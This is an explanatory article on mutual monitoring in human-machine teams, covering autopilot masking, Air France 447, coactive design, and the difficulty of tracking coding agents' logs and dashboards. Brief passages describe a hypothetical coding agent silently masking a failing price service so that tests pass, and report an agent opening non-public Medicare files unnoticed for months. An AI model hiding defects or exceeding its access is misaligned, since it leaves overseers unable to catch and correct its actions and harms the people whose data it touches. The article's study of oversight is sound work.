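# How People and Machines Monitor Each Other in Teams, and Why Actions Go Unnoticed

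## What it means for people and machines to monitor each other

Mutual monitoring means the members of a team keep track of one another's actions while doing their own work. Psychologists developed the idea by studying all-human teams, many of them military. Teams also need mutual monitoring when some members are machines, such as an autopilot, a car that steers itself, a factory robot, or an AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a long task in many steps). Either the people or the machines can make a mistake that the other could have caught.

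When an airliner flies through icing conditions, more ice can build up on one wing than on the other, so the wings lift unequally and the aircraft tends to roll. If the autopilot is flying, it counters the roll, and counters it harder as the ice thickens. The pilot, busy with the radio, thinks the flight is normal because nothing shows that the autopilot is nearing its limit. When the pilot finally has to take over, late and unprepared, the aircraft is hard to hold level. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich, 2004) describes this problem and notes that it had played a part in several aviation incidents and accidents.

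A partner is any team member, human or machine, whose actions another member may need to notice. The monitor is whichever member is observing at a given moment. In the icing case, the autopilot is the partner and the pilot is the monitor. The roles swap when the pilot types a wrong altitude into the flight computer.

Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?*, reviewed about twenty years of research on teams and put mutual monitoring among the five core components of teamwork. Another is backup behaviour, which means correcting a partner's action or taking over part of the task. Its three forms are giving the partner feedback, helping with the task, and doing the task outright. In the icing case, the pilot could help by switching on the de-icing equipment or take over by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. The pilot can hardly give feedback in the ordinary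 sense, because a conventional autopilot does not improve in response to it.

On this account, monitoring improves a team's results only through the backup that follows from it. If a pilot sees a problem and does nothing, the team does no better than if the pilot had missed it. Salas and colleagues proposed this for others to test, and acknowledged that testing it is hard because monitoring leaves no outward trace as long as nobody makes an error. A pilot studying the instruments looks much the same as one daydreaming in front of them. The evidence on backup is a little more direct. According to the review, an experiment by Johnston and Briggs (1968) found that teams whose members could compensate for each other under high stress made fewer errors. But unneeded help delays the helper's own work.

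A monitor needs situation awareness to step in sensibly. Mica Endsley (1995) divides it into three levels, which *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies to teams that include AI agents. The monitor perceives what is happening (the autopilot is holding a steady correction to one side), understands what it means (ice is pulling one wing down) and projects what comes next (the correction will soon reach its limit). A pilot who sees the correction but attributes it to a crosswind has reached the first level but not the second.

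### Why this is more than supervision

Supervisory control is an older engineering arrangement in which people watch machines. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a 1976 definition in which the human sets the goals, checks whether operations are proceeding normally, and intervenes when they are not. The monitoring is one-way, since the arrangement does not require the machine to detect that its supervisor has typed the wrong number or stopped paying attention. A supervisor's main job is to watch, and they risk ending up out of the loop (no longer following the process and slow to step back in). Members of a team who monitor each other have to fit the watching in around other work.

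Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, point to research on the need for machines to maintain a model of the state of the people they work with, including their abilities. Most effort has gone into helping people understand machines. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, observe that work on explainable AI often teaches the person about the machine while the machine keeps no model of the person. They also offer a sensible reading of words such as "understands" when applied to an AI agent, which is that they refer to the representations the agent maintains and the actions it produces, without implying humanlike experience. "Notices" and "recognises" can be read the same way.

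Researchers disagree about whether to call such a machine a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word misleads users into expecting a perfect teammate, which designers cannot deliver. He preferred terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clearer that the machine serves human goals and that humans stay in control. The National Academies committee granted that these arguments have merit and that current AI fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the word. It noted that soldiers have long worked with dogs and sea mammals, and that nobody considers a search dog its handler's equal. In the committee's view, a team consists of members who hold different roles and depend on each other to reach a common goal, which may describe an AI system but not a rifle or a map. The committee also held that the word implies no loss of human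 control. Gupta and colleagues raise a point closer to Shneiderman's view, that an AI agent may carry its designers' goals, such as profit, which the rest of the team does not share. Both sides want people in charge, so much of the disagreement is about what users will infer from the word. Shneiderman could well be right about that, but people would still need to monitor the machine, just as a pilot needs to know what the autopilot is doing with the ailerons.

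### The agreement behind joint work

In Klein and his co-authors' theory, the icing case is a failure of teamwork as well as a gap in the display. They argued that people who work together enter into a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and keep the coordination from breaking down. If a pilot's next action depends on what the autopilot will do, the pilot can plan only by predicting the autopilot. Predictions fail when conditions change, so the partners must also be able to redirect each other. Neither can interpret the other's signals without common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. All of this takes effort and weakens if nobody renews it, so Klein and his co-authors made it a continuing commitment.

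A partner who can no longer do its part therefore has to tell the others, because they will otherwise keep planning around it. The 2004 paper's example is a driver who turns on the hazard lights while rushing someone to hospital. The lights warn other drivers that this driver has stopped following the usual rules and that they shouldn't rely on those rules to predict what the car will do.

The paper turns this into ten requirements for a machine. It should signal when it cannot fulfil its role, behave predictably, accept direction, and make its state, limits and next actions obvious. It should model what its human partners are trying to do and whether they are in trouble, and interpret their signals. It should also negotiate goals and plan jointly with them, draw their attention to what matters without flooding them with messages, and keep the effort of coordination low. Later designers made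 observability, predictability and directability the central requirements.

The paper acknowledges that these demands can conflict. A machine that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict, and an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late. According to the paper, no automation that existed in 2004 or was on the horizon could enter fully into the compact, and the best that could be hoped for was something like a young child or a novice on the team.

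A machine that meets only some of the demands can worsen coordination across a team. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2016) studied three-member crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, with software in one of the three positions. The software could exchange messages with its human partners in a restricted form of English but, according to the National Academies, did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, so the crew processed its targets later. The humans then began to work the way the software did, and the whole crew's coordination deteriorated.

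Language models have removed the restriction on English, but it isn't clear that they have removed the problem. A review by Lindley and colleagues cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and others in which language models wrote turns for existing dialogues. The models produced fewer of the small acts by which people establish that they have understood each other, such as acknowledging a message or asking what it meant, than people did. Newer models have replaced those, but the review also cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which models failed to ask clarifying questions, or cleared up an ambiguous phrase but missed that the two sides had different tasks in mind. Another study in the review, from 2026, found that people give AI models infrequent and poor feedback.

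Machines may also have become harder to predict. Lou and colleagues argue that an AI agent chooses and revises its path as it goes, so nobody can specify that path beforehand. They add that updates to its model, instructions or memory can make the same agent behave differently from one session to the next. A person who learned how the agent behaved last month may therefore be relying on outdated expectations. Lou and colleagues even suggest that a person and an agent could share an accurate picture of the work while the person loses any real oversight of it. Their paper is a commentary and reports no experiment, so this suggestion is best read as a warning about what to check.

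### The four steps of a correction

For a monitor to put right a partner's wrong action, four things have to happen in order:

1. The partner's action is shown: it leaves some sign that the monitor could perceive.
2. The monitor notices the sign.
3. The monitor recognises the action as wrong.
4. The monitor corrects it, or gets the partner to, before the harm is done.

In the icing case the chain breaks at the first step, but it can break just as easily at a later one. Klein and his co-authors watched an army exercise in which someone entered a critical event on the large display that the whole staff shared. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his officers had seen the change, so he called the officer to make sure. He was right not to assume that the officer had noticed the event just because it was on the display.

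How work is organized affects what people can notice. Salas and colleagues contrast a crew loading a removal van, who see each other's mistakes as they happen, with workers on an assembly line, who may see only the product that reaches them. If an earlier worker leaves a screw loose, the next worker has to find it in the product. A person reviewing finished analysis code from an AI agent is in the same position as the assembly worker. For the third step, the monitor needs some idea of what the partner should be doing. Salas and colleagues treat that shared understanding as a prerequisite for any monitoring.

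Since each step can happen only if the one before it did, the chance of catching a wrong action is a product of conditional probabilities (the vertical bar reads "given"):

P(caught) = P(shown) × P(noticed | shown) × P(recognised | noticed) × P(corrected | recognised)

Suppose that every step works nine times out of ten. Of 1,000 wrong actions, 900 leave a visible sign, and the monitor notices 810, recognises 729 as wrong and corrects 656. About a third of the errors go uncorrected, even though each step fails only one time in ten.

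Now suppose the monitor notices only half of what the partner shows, while the other three steps stay at 0.9.

| Change | Wrong actions caught |
|---|---|
| None (noticing at 0.5, the rest at 0.9) | 36.5% |
| Raise one of the strong steps from 0.9 to 1.0 | 40.5% |
| Raise noticing from 0.5 to 0.6 | 43.7% |
| Make all three strong steps perfect | 50.0% |
| Raise noticing from 0.5 to 0.9 | 65.6% |

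With these numbers, a ten-point improvement at the weak step raises the total 1.8 times as much as the same improvement at a strong one, and no amount of work on the strong steps can lift the total above one half. So the weakest step is usually the one to work on. But if a point of improvement there costs more than 1.8 times as much as a point at a strong step, the money raises the total more at the strong step, at least until that step has no room left to improve.

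The formula is exact but easy to misuse. Changing one of the four numbers can change the others. If a new display shows every action (1.0 instead of 0.9) but its clutter cuts noticing from 0.9 to 0.8, the total drops slightly, from 65.6% to 64.8%. The formula also counts only wrong actions, so it leaves out false alarms. A monitor who objected to everything would score perfectly on the third step, but the false alarms would make them useless as a colleague.

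The same four steps apply when a machine monitors a person, but the weak points are usually different. Suppose a controller clears the pilot by radio to descend to 13,000 feet and the pilot enters 3,000. The machine receives the entry as data, so the first two steps are almost certain to succeed. It is less certain to recognise the error, because the clearance was spoken and the machine may have no record of it to compare with the entry. If the machine does detect the mismatch, it may only display a warning on a screen, which the pilot must then notice, understand and act on.

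## How an action becomes visible to the partner

A monitor can find out about a partner's action by watching the partner do it, seeing what the action changed in the shared work, or getting a report of it. Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg drew this distinction in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (2002), a paper about software that lets several people edit the same document or drawing at once. "Workspace awareness" is their term for a person's running knowledge of what the others are doing in their shared space.

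Suppose two architects share a paper floor plan and one erases a wall. The other may learn of this by seeing the hand with the eraser, noticing that the wall is gone, or hearing "I've taken that wall out". If they share the plan on screens in different cities, the second architect can't see the first one's hand, and one keystroke can delete the wall while the second is looking at the staircase.

Watching an action requires no extra effort from the person performing it, who has to move their hand anyway, but the monitor must be looking at the right moment. The action's effect lasts longer than the movement, though it often appears late and may not show who caused it or why. A report can include the reason, but someone has to make the effort to give it, and people who don't realise they have made a mistake won't report it.

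People who work side by side use all three, and they put some effort into being easy to follow. In *Collaboration and Control* (1992), Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied a London Underground control room, where the controller who ran the train service sat near an assistant who made announcements to passengers. The assistant would overhear the controller talking to a driver and start on an announcement without being asked. Controllers also talked aloud while they reworked the timetable. They were not addressing anybody in particular, but their colleagues could follow changes that would otherwise have been pencil marks on paper.

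An autopilot or an AI agent has no hands to watch and no voice to overhear on the telephone. Unless a designer builds a substitute for these cues, people learn what it is doing only from the effects of its actions and from reports. The same can happen between two people when they work through a machine.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators BEA, reconstructs what the crew did. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings went wrong, the autopilot disconnected, and one copilot began to fly by hand while the other monitored him. The flying pilot pulled the nose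 up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

In older airliners, the two control columns move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. The A330 has a sidestick on the outer side of each pilot's seat, and moving one does not move the other. The monitoring pilot could not feel his colleague's inputs, and his colleague's stick was on the far side of the colleague's body, so he had to rely on the instruments and what his colleague told him.

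The monitoring pilot noticed the climb. For about twelve seconds he attended to the flight path, told his colleague "according to all three you're climbing", and asked him to stabilise, watch the speed and descend. He did not give a target pitch angle or altitude. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The BEA thinks the monitoring pilot took the lower nose, and the change he felt in vertical acceleration, as enough of a sign that his colleague would finish the correction. The monitoring pilot went back to looking for the failure.

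A linked stick would have given him better evidence at that moment. The aircraft's nose was moving the right way, but it would have done so with either a proper correction or a half-hearted one. He could have judged from the stick's position how hard his colleague was pushing. Later, the stall warning sounded because the nose was too high for the speed and the wings were losing lift. A linked stick would then have moved back toward him as his colleague kept pulling.

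Whether he would have used that evidence is much less certain. He would have needed a hand or an eye on his own stick, and he was busy with switches and with calling the captain back. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning, which was far harder to miss than a stick moving a few centimetres. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between when the autopilot was lost and when that warning began. Linked sticks would have made the action visible, but the copilots were also failing to notice and recognise signals.

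The flying pilot also lost track of what his colleague was doing. The monitoring pilot, on his own initiative, changed the source of the airspeed data on the flying pilot's display. According to the BEA, this prolonged the invalid reading because the original source was about to recover. About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the flying pilot said he had no control of the aircraft. The monitoring pilot called out that he was taking over and pushed his stick to the left, and the flying pilot immediately took control back. The investigators could not explain why. Smithsonian Magazine's commentary *The Verdict on Air France 447* argues that the two men never clearly settled who was flying.

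When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling fast but was still close to the altitude at which he had left it. The instruments showed him its current state but not the history he needed to explain it. He had seen none of the actions that led to that state, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA considers that he would have had to question them about the sequence of events, and that the urgency prevented it.

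### Linked and unlinked sticks

Airbus had reasons for leaving the A320's sticks unlinked. Uehara and Niedermeier explain in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring’s Awareness During Flare* that a mechanical link could let a single failure disable both sticks, so the designers would have to add a mechanism to separate them. A link also adds friction, play and inertia, which make a small stick less pleasant to fly with. These reasons are serious, since a jammed pair of sticks could be worse than a pair that gives no information about the other pilot's inputs.

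Uehara and Niedermeier ran an experiment at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, to find out what the monitoring pilot loses when their stick doesn't move with the flying pilot's. A test pilot first recorded landings in a simulator resembling an A320. Some were normal. In others, he raised the nose too little just before touchdown, causing a hard landing, or raised it too far. Twelve pilots with airline experience then monitored replays of five landings. They monitored each landing twice, once with a stick that moved as the test pilot's had and once with a stick that stayed still. They could take over below 50 feet if they judged it necessary.

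All twelve pilots rated the moving stick as at least "useful" for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and nine rated it "very useful" or "extremely useful". This is decent evidence that pilots can perceive those inputs through the stick under the experiment's very favorable conditions. The experimenters told the pilots to keep a hand loosely on the stick, showed them examples of bad landings beforehand, and gave them no radio traffic to deal with. The partner was a recording, so the pilots could not talk to him. The ratings are also opinions from people who knew which version they were using.

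An earlier experiment by the same researchers also found that a moving stick could improve the monitoring pilot's situation awareness, although only four pilots took part. Its scenario was based on a 2009 accident in which an aircraft stalled in cruise. Linked sticks can also help a pilot correct a partner. The researchers describe a simulator study by Summers and others in which the flying pilot responded fastest to the monitoring pilot's inputs when the sticks were linked. The pilots in that study preferred linked sticks, partly because the force on the stick conveyed urgency.

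In a survey by Field and Harris, airline pilots reported that the position of a conventional control column helped them anticipate the aircraft's pitch and roll. The column moves before the aircraft has finished responding, so even when the instruments work, a pilot who feels the movement learns of the action earlier than one who waits for its effect. A landing flare lasts a few seconds, so the time gained could be most of the time available for a correction.

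The choice has also become less stark, because active sidesticks contain motors that let a computer make one stick follow the other without a rod between them. *Influence of Variable Inceptor Coupling on Dual Pilot Helicopters using Active Sidesticks* describes simulator trials with nine pilots, seven of them test pilots, in which electronic linking helped flight instructors' situation awareness. The paper also proposes a range of forces at which the link should release automatically, which partly addresses the old worry about one stick holding the other. Motors and software can fail too. On the evidence for awareness alone, linking looks better, but these studies are small and rely heavily on pilots' ratings, and none shows that airliners with linked sticks crash less often.

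### How automation hides trouble by dealing with it

On Air France 447 the autopilot disconnected at once, and the crew at least knew that it had. The problem is harder when the automation keeps compensating for a fault. On 19 February 1985 China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on the right wing lost thrust. The unequal thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered the pull and kept the wings close to level for some time, while the crew worked on the engine and the speed dropped.

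When the autopilot's correction was no longer enough, the aircraft began to roll. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Two people were seriously hurt. In its 1986 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also recognised that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

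The masking follows from what an autopilot is for. Call the disturbance *d* and the autopilot's correction *u*. The crew sees the difference:

visible deviation = *d* − *u*

As long as the autopilot's correction *u* matches the disturbance *d*, the deviation is zero, however large both have become. Suppose the autopilot can apply at most 10 units of correction and the disturbance grows by one unit a minute. A pilot who watches only the deviation sees nothing for ten minutes, and then the aircraft starts to roll when the autopilot has no correction left. If the pilot can see the correction growing, most of those ten minutes are available to act. The icing case in the previous section works the same way.

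When automation compensates for a problem, a display of the result is a poor way to show what the machine is doing. Its partner needs to see how much of its capacity the machine is using and how much is left.

Software can also hide trouble like this. A coding agent might be repairing a web shop whose supplier's price service keeps failing. The agent adds a line that makes the shop display yesterday's price whenever the service fails. The page loads and the tests pass, so the owner sees a working shop, but it may be selling at the wrong price. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no failed check or other visible sign. The owner could find it in the changed code or in a report from the agent, but not by looking at the page.

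### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for working out in advance what each partner must be able to see. It starts from the premise that designers tend to divide a job into tasks, assign each task to the person or the machine, and then forget the connections between them. Some of those connections are "hard", as when a robot cannot lift a heavy load without help. Others are "soft", meaning that the job could go ahead without them but would go better with them, as when one worker tells another to watch their step. The researchers suspect that handling the soft connections well often distinguishes a great team from a good one.

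Every connection that the designer decides to support creates requirements of three kinds:

- Observability: a partner can perceive the relevant parts of the other's state, and of what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each partner's actions are regular enough that the other can rely on them when planning.
- Directability: each partner can influence what the other does, through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

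All three apply in both directions, so the robot may also need to observe the person. The aim is to have enough of each, because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

They used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A remote operator had to get a simulated humanoid robot to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot's grip was hard to check because its hand blocked the view of the hose. The team used the robot's sensor data to build a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any side. The operator changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per run of the hose task.

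The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. The robot could not check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either, so the attempts kept failing. The team then made the replay pause at each step and display the next movement. The operator could now see a mistake coming but could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

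During the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 of these recorded sequences. Half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them. The first two versions had worked badly because nobody could see the error in the first or do much about it in the second.

The team came first with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is weaker evidence for the method than it might seem, because the competition compared whole teams with different engineers and software, and nobody ran the same team without the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features, but they claim that the method has the advantage of being repeatable by other people.

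### An interdependence table for a person and a coding agent

The main tool of coactive design is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into steps, writes down what each step requires, and lists the possible ways of sharing the step, in which one member performs it and another may support it. For the performer, green means able to do the step, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For the supporter, green means help that makes the step faster, yellow means help that makes it more reliable, orange means help that the performer cannot do without, and red means no useful help to offer.

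Suppose a coding agent has to fix a firm's invoicing program because the invoices are sometimes a penny out. The firm could round the tax on each item or only on the total. If three items each carry 33.4p of tax, rounding each item gives 99p, and rounding only the total gives £1.00.

| Step | What it requires | Agent performs | Person supports | Person performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
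| Settle the rounding rule | Knowing what the accounts office expects | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
| Find the faulty code | Searching the program | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Change the code | Editing a few lines | Green | Red | Green | Green |
| Check the new totals | Real invoices to compare with | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |

The agent can guess the rounding rule from the old code, but that code is faulty, so it needs the person's help. It should state the rule it intends to use (observability), always do so before it edits anything (predictability), and accept a different rule if the person prefers one (directability). If the rule appears only in the finished code, the person has to infer it from a changed line. When the roles are reversed, the person chooses the rule, and the agent can save time by listing every place where the program rounds a number.

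The agent will probably find the fault alone, but the person may remember that somebody changed the discount calculation last week, which would make the search more reliable. To make use of such knowledge, the agent only needs to show a short note listing the files it suspects and give the person a way to point it elsewhere. It need not stop and wait for a reply, because the help is optional.

The agent can change the code on its own, and the person has nothing useful to add while it types, so a live view of every keystroke would only take up screen space. The finished change must still be available because the person may need it to check the work.

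The agent can write and run tests of the invoice totals, but if it has misunderstood the rounding rule, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding and pass. It has no access to the invoices the accounts office has approved. The person needs to see the old, new and approved totals side by side, and the agent must hold the release until the person has looked. When the person checks the invoices, their attention may slip by the hundredth, so the agent can recalculate them all and mark the mismatches.

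The colours are judgements about one agent on one job. A designer who is too optimistic, and marks the agent green for checking and the person's support red, will build a system in which nobody can see a wrong total before it goes out. That is roughly what happened with the hose. Johnson and colleagues advise revising the table as the design develops, and it would make sense to revise it again whenever an AI agent's underlying model changes.

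The table's weakness becomes obvious with more than one agent. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) object that coactive design does not represent the work of coordinating and does not scale well to many people and machines. In the invoice example, the person must help with two of the four steps, so six agents on similar jobs would need help twelve times. The table does not show whether those twelve times are spread over a day or all fall within the same ten minutes.

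Their alternative represents the job as a network of functions and resources, treats coordination as work, and simulates how the demands rise and fall over time. They demonstrated it on a disaster robotics case and present it as a way to explore early designs rather than to predict performance. It addresses a real gap, but the simpler table is probably enough for one person and one agent.

### What an agent's log lets people reconstruct

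AI agents usually keep a log of the commands they run, the files they change and the messages they write. If the log is complete, each of these actions leaves a sign, but someone reading the log may still not be able to work out what happened.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at one company who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The participants kept the agents in separate windows and glanced between them, watching for a spinner to stop. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that called for immediate action. They would return to a window and find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. By the time one participant got back to an agent, he could not remember or even find what he had told it to do. Several kept their own written notes of decisions and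 outcomes because the agents' histories were hard to use.

A second group of 16 developers, mostly newer to this way of working, reported similar trouble. Eleven had missed changes in an agent's status, and fifteen had found it difficult to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Somewhat like the returning captain on Air France 447, they can see the present state of the work but have little idea how it came about. Unlike the captain, they have a written record, but they have to find the relevant part.

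The volume of text that coding agents produce makes it hard for a person to follow their work. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. While writing, one agent is therefore six to nine times as fast as a person reading, and three agents together are 19 to 26 times as fast.

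More data can hide an action even when all of it is accurate. The same paper cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words for a single user task, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. Suppose that one short passage in a log of that length records a wrong action, and that a developer has two minutes to read the log. The developer can read about 476 words, or 15% of it. If the passage is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of reaching it is also about 15%. With three such logs and the same two minutes, the chance drops to about 5%.

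Adding more detail to the log further lowers the chance that the developer will see a wrong action, because the action takes up a smaller share of the text. A list of the files that the agent opened and changed might run to 60 words, and the developer could read it in 15 seconds. The list would omit nearly everything else, but it would show whether the agent had opened a file unrelated to the task. People can also miss things in text they do read, which is a separate problem of limited attention.

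An action can also go unnoticed for far longer than any single task lasts. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Nobody noticed until August, when a correction could limit the consequences but not prevent the access. Even if a record of the access was available in June, it was of little help if nobody read it until August.

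### Displays for several agents at once

One remedy is to summarize the logs. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, which combines a planning tool, a logger and a dashboard. The dashboard has a card for each task, showing the agent's status, the files it has touched and a one-line summary that a language model writes from the log. When an agent has a question, its card turns yellow and blinks. Users can open a longer summary or the agent's own window for more detail.

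The 16 developers each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with an ordinary coding assistant. They had 20 minutes for six tasks. With ParallelPilot they completed 5.69 tasks on average, compared with 4.19 without it, and their rate of completion per minute was 63% higher. Their peak number of simultaneous agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. On a seven-point scale, their ratings changed as follows:

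| Statement | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first two improvements are large and statistically significant, but the last two are small and could easily be due to chance. With only 16 participants, the study might have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to think the display made the agents much easier to correct. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary assistant.

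The productivity figures also warrant caution. The researchers tested their own system on colleagues from the same company, using short tasks that required no code review. They confirmed that each completed task corresponded to a change in the code but did not fully test whether the change was correct, so a developer who quickly accepted a wrong change could have scored well. They tested the planning tool, logger and dashboard only together, so it is unclear how much the dashboard contributed.

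Some participants saw drawbacks to the overview. Two said that checking each window by hand had forced them to work out again what every agent was doing, which kept the details fresh. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". One preferred the ordinary assistant, partly because they felt less in control with the more abstract view.

A developer reading the code sees an action's effect directly, but one reading the summary card sees a model's report that leaves some details out. If the invoice agent used the wrong rounding rule, the card might read "completed: totals corrected", which would be a fair summary of a log that contained the same mistake. Long and colleagues recommend that such tools give developers a quick way back from the overview to the evidence. For the invoices, that means putting the approved totals next to the new ones, one click from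 the card.

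## Where a human monitor looks and what goes unnoticed

A display that shows a partner's action clearly doesn't help if nobody looks at it in time. A person with other work can't watch a partner continuously. They glance at the display, return to their own task, glance again later, and have to infer what happened in between. Monitoring is part of an airline crew's job, but Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) report in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* that crews failed to detect 64% of the unintentional errors in an archive of audited flights.

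### How often a monitor has to look

In the 1950s and 1960s the human-factors researcher John Senders studied how often a person has to look at a moving dial to keep track of it. He started from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem in communications engineering. If the fastest movement in a signal repeats *W* times a second (its bandwidth), an observer needs at least 2*W* samples a second to reconstruct the signal. A pointer whose fastest swing takes five seconds has a bandwidth of 0.2, so the observer must look at least every 2.5 seconds. An observer who can also read the pointer's speed and direction at each glance needs only half as many looks.

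*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Their glances per second at each dial were about 0.05 + 2.44*W*, fairly close to what the theory predicts. When five other students watched six dials, the rate rose less steeply with *W*, at 0.18 + 0.61*W*. This second group looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest about half as often. Senders suspected that the students kept forgetting where the slow pointers were.

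The six-dial experiment had only five participants, so Eisma and colleagues repeated it with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. They found nearly the same relationship. The students caught only about half of the threshold crossings, even though watching the dials was their only task.

The theorem applies to someone who wants to follow every movement. A monitor in a team usually needs to catch an occasional deviation, which makes for a simpler calculation. Suppose a deviation is visible for *D* seconds and the monitor looks every *T* seconds. If *T* is at least as long as *D*, then:

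P(the monitor looks in time) = *D* / *T*

A monitor who looks every 40 seconds catches a 10-second deviation 25% of the time, and one who looks every 15 seconds catches it 67% of the time. These percentages assume that the glances are brief and evenly spaced, that the deviation is equally likely to begin at any moment, that nothing draws the monitor's eyes to it, and that the monitor notices it whenever they look.

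Evenly spaced glances are the kindest of these assumptions. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, discuss three models that Senders used, and only one of them has the observer looking at regular intervals. If the glances come at random moments with the same average gap, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−*D*/*T*):

| Average gap between glances | Caught, regular glances | Caught, random glances | Time spent looking, at 1 second a glance |
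|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 25% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 15 seconds | 67% | 49% | 6.7% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | 63% | 10% |

Doubling the time a deviation stays visible helps exactly as much as halving the gap between glances, and it takes none of the monitor's time. If an error message stays on the screen until someone dismisses it, even a person who looks every 40 seconds will find it after 20 seconds on average. The same person will miss a line in an AI agent's log if it scrolls out of view between glances.

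People can also do better than a fixed schedule by using what they see to decide when to look again. In the 2018 replication, students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. A slow drift, unlike a sudden change, gives a monitor time to become suspicious and check more often.

### What draws the eyes

The SEEV model predicts how a person divides their glances among several places. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe a version in which the four influences add up, each with its own weight:

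attraction of a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly something stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change there, which corresponds to Senders' bandwidth. Value is how much missing the change would matter to the task.

The model explains why pilots often neglect the line of abbreviations on the main flight display that shows the autopilot's mode. The mode determines how the autopilot responds to a given input or situation, so a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind will predict the aircraft's next move wrongly. The abbreviations therefore have high value, but they are small and seldom change. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) describes an experiment by Björklund and others in which twelve professional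 pilots flew a simulated trip from Amsterdam to London. The autopilot's modes changed 418 times, and the pilots never looked at about 40% of the changes.

Another simulator study in the review had more encouraging results. The flying pilot looked at the modes every 9.5 seconds on average, and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. If pilots spaced their glances evenly at those intervals, they would hardly ever leave a change unchecked. The studies used different simulators and scenarios, but clustered glances could also explain part of the difference in results, since an average doesn't show the long stretches between clusters.

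The dial experiments separate the other influences fairly well. Students divided their attention much more in line with the dials' speeds when Eisma and colleagues put the fastest dials in the middle of the panel, where the eyes had less far to travel, than when the fastest dials were at the edges. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) later tested salience by having 33 students watch the dials either normally or through a circular window that moved with their gaze and hid everything outside it. Blocking peripheral vision cut the share of crossings they caught from 46.8% to 31.1%.

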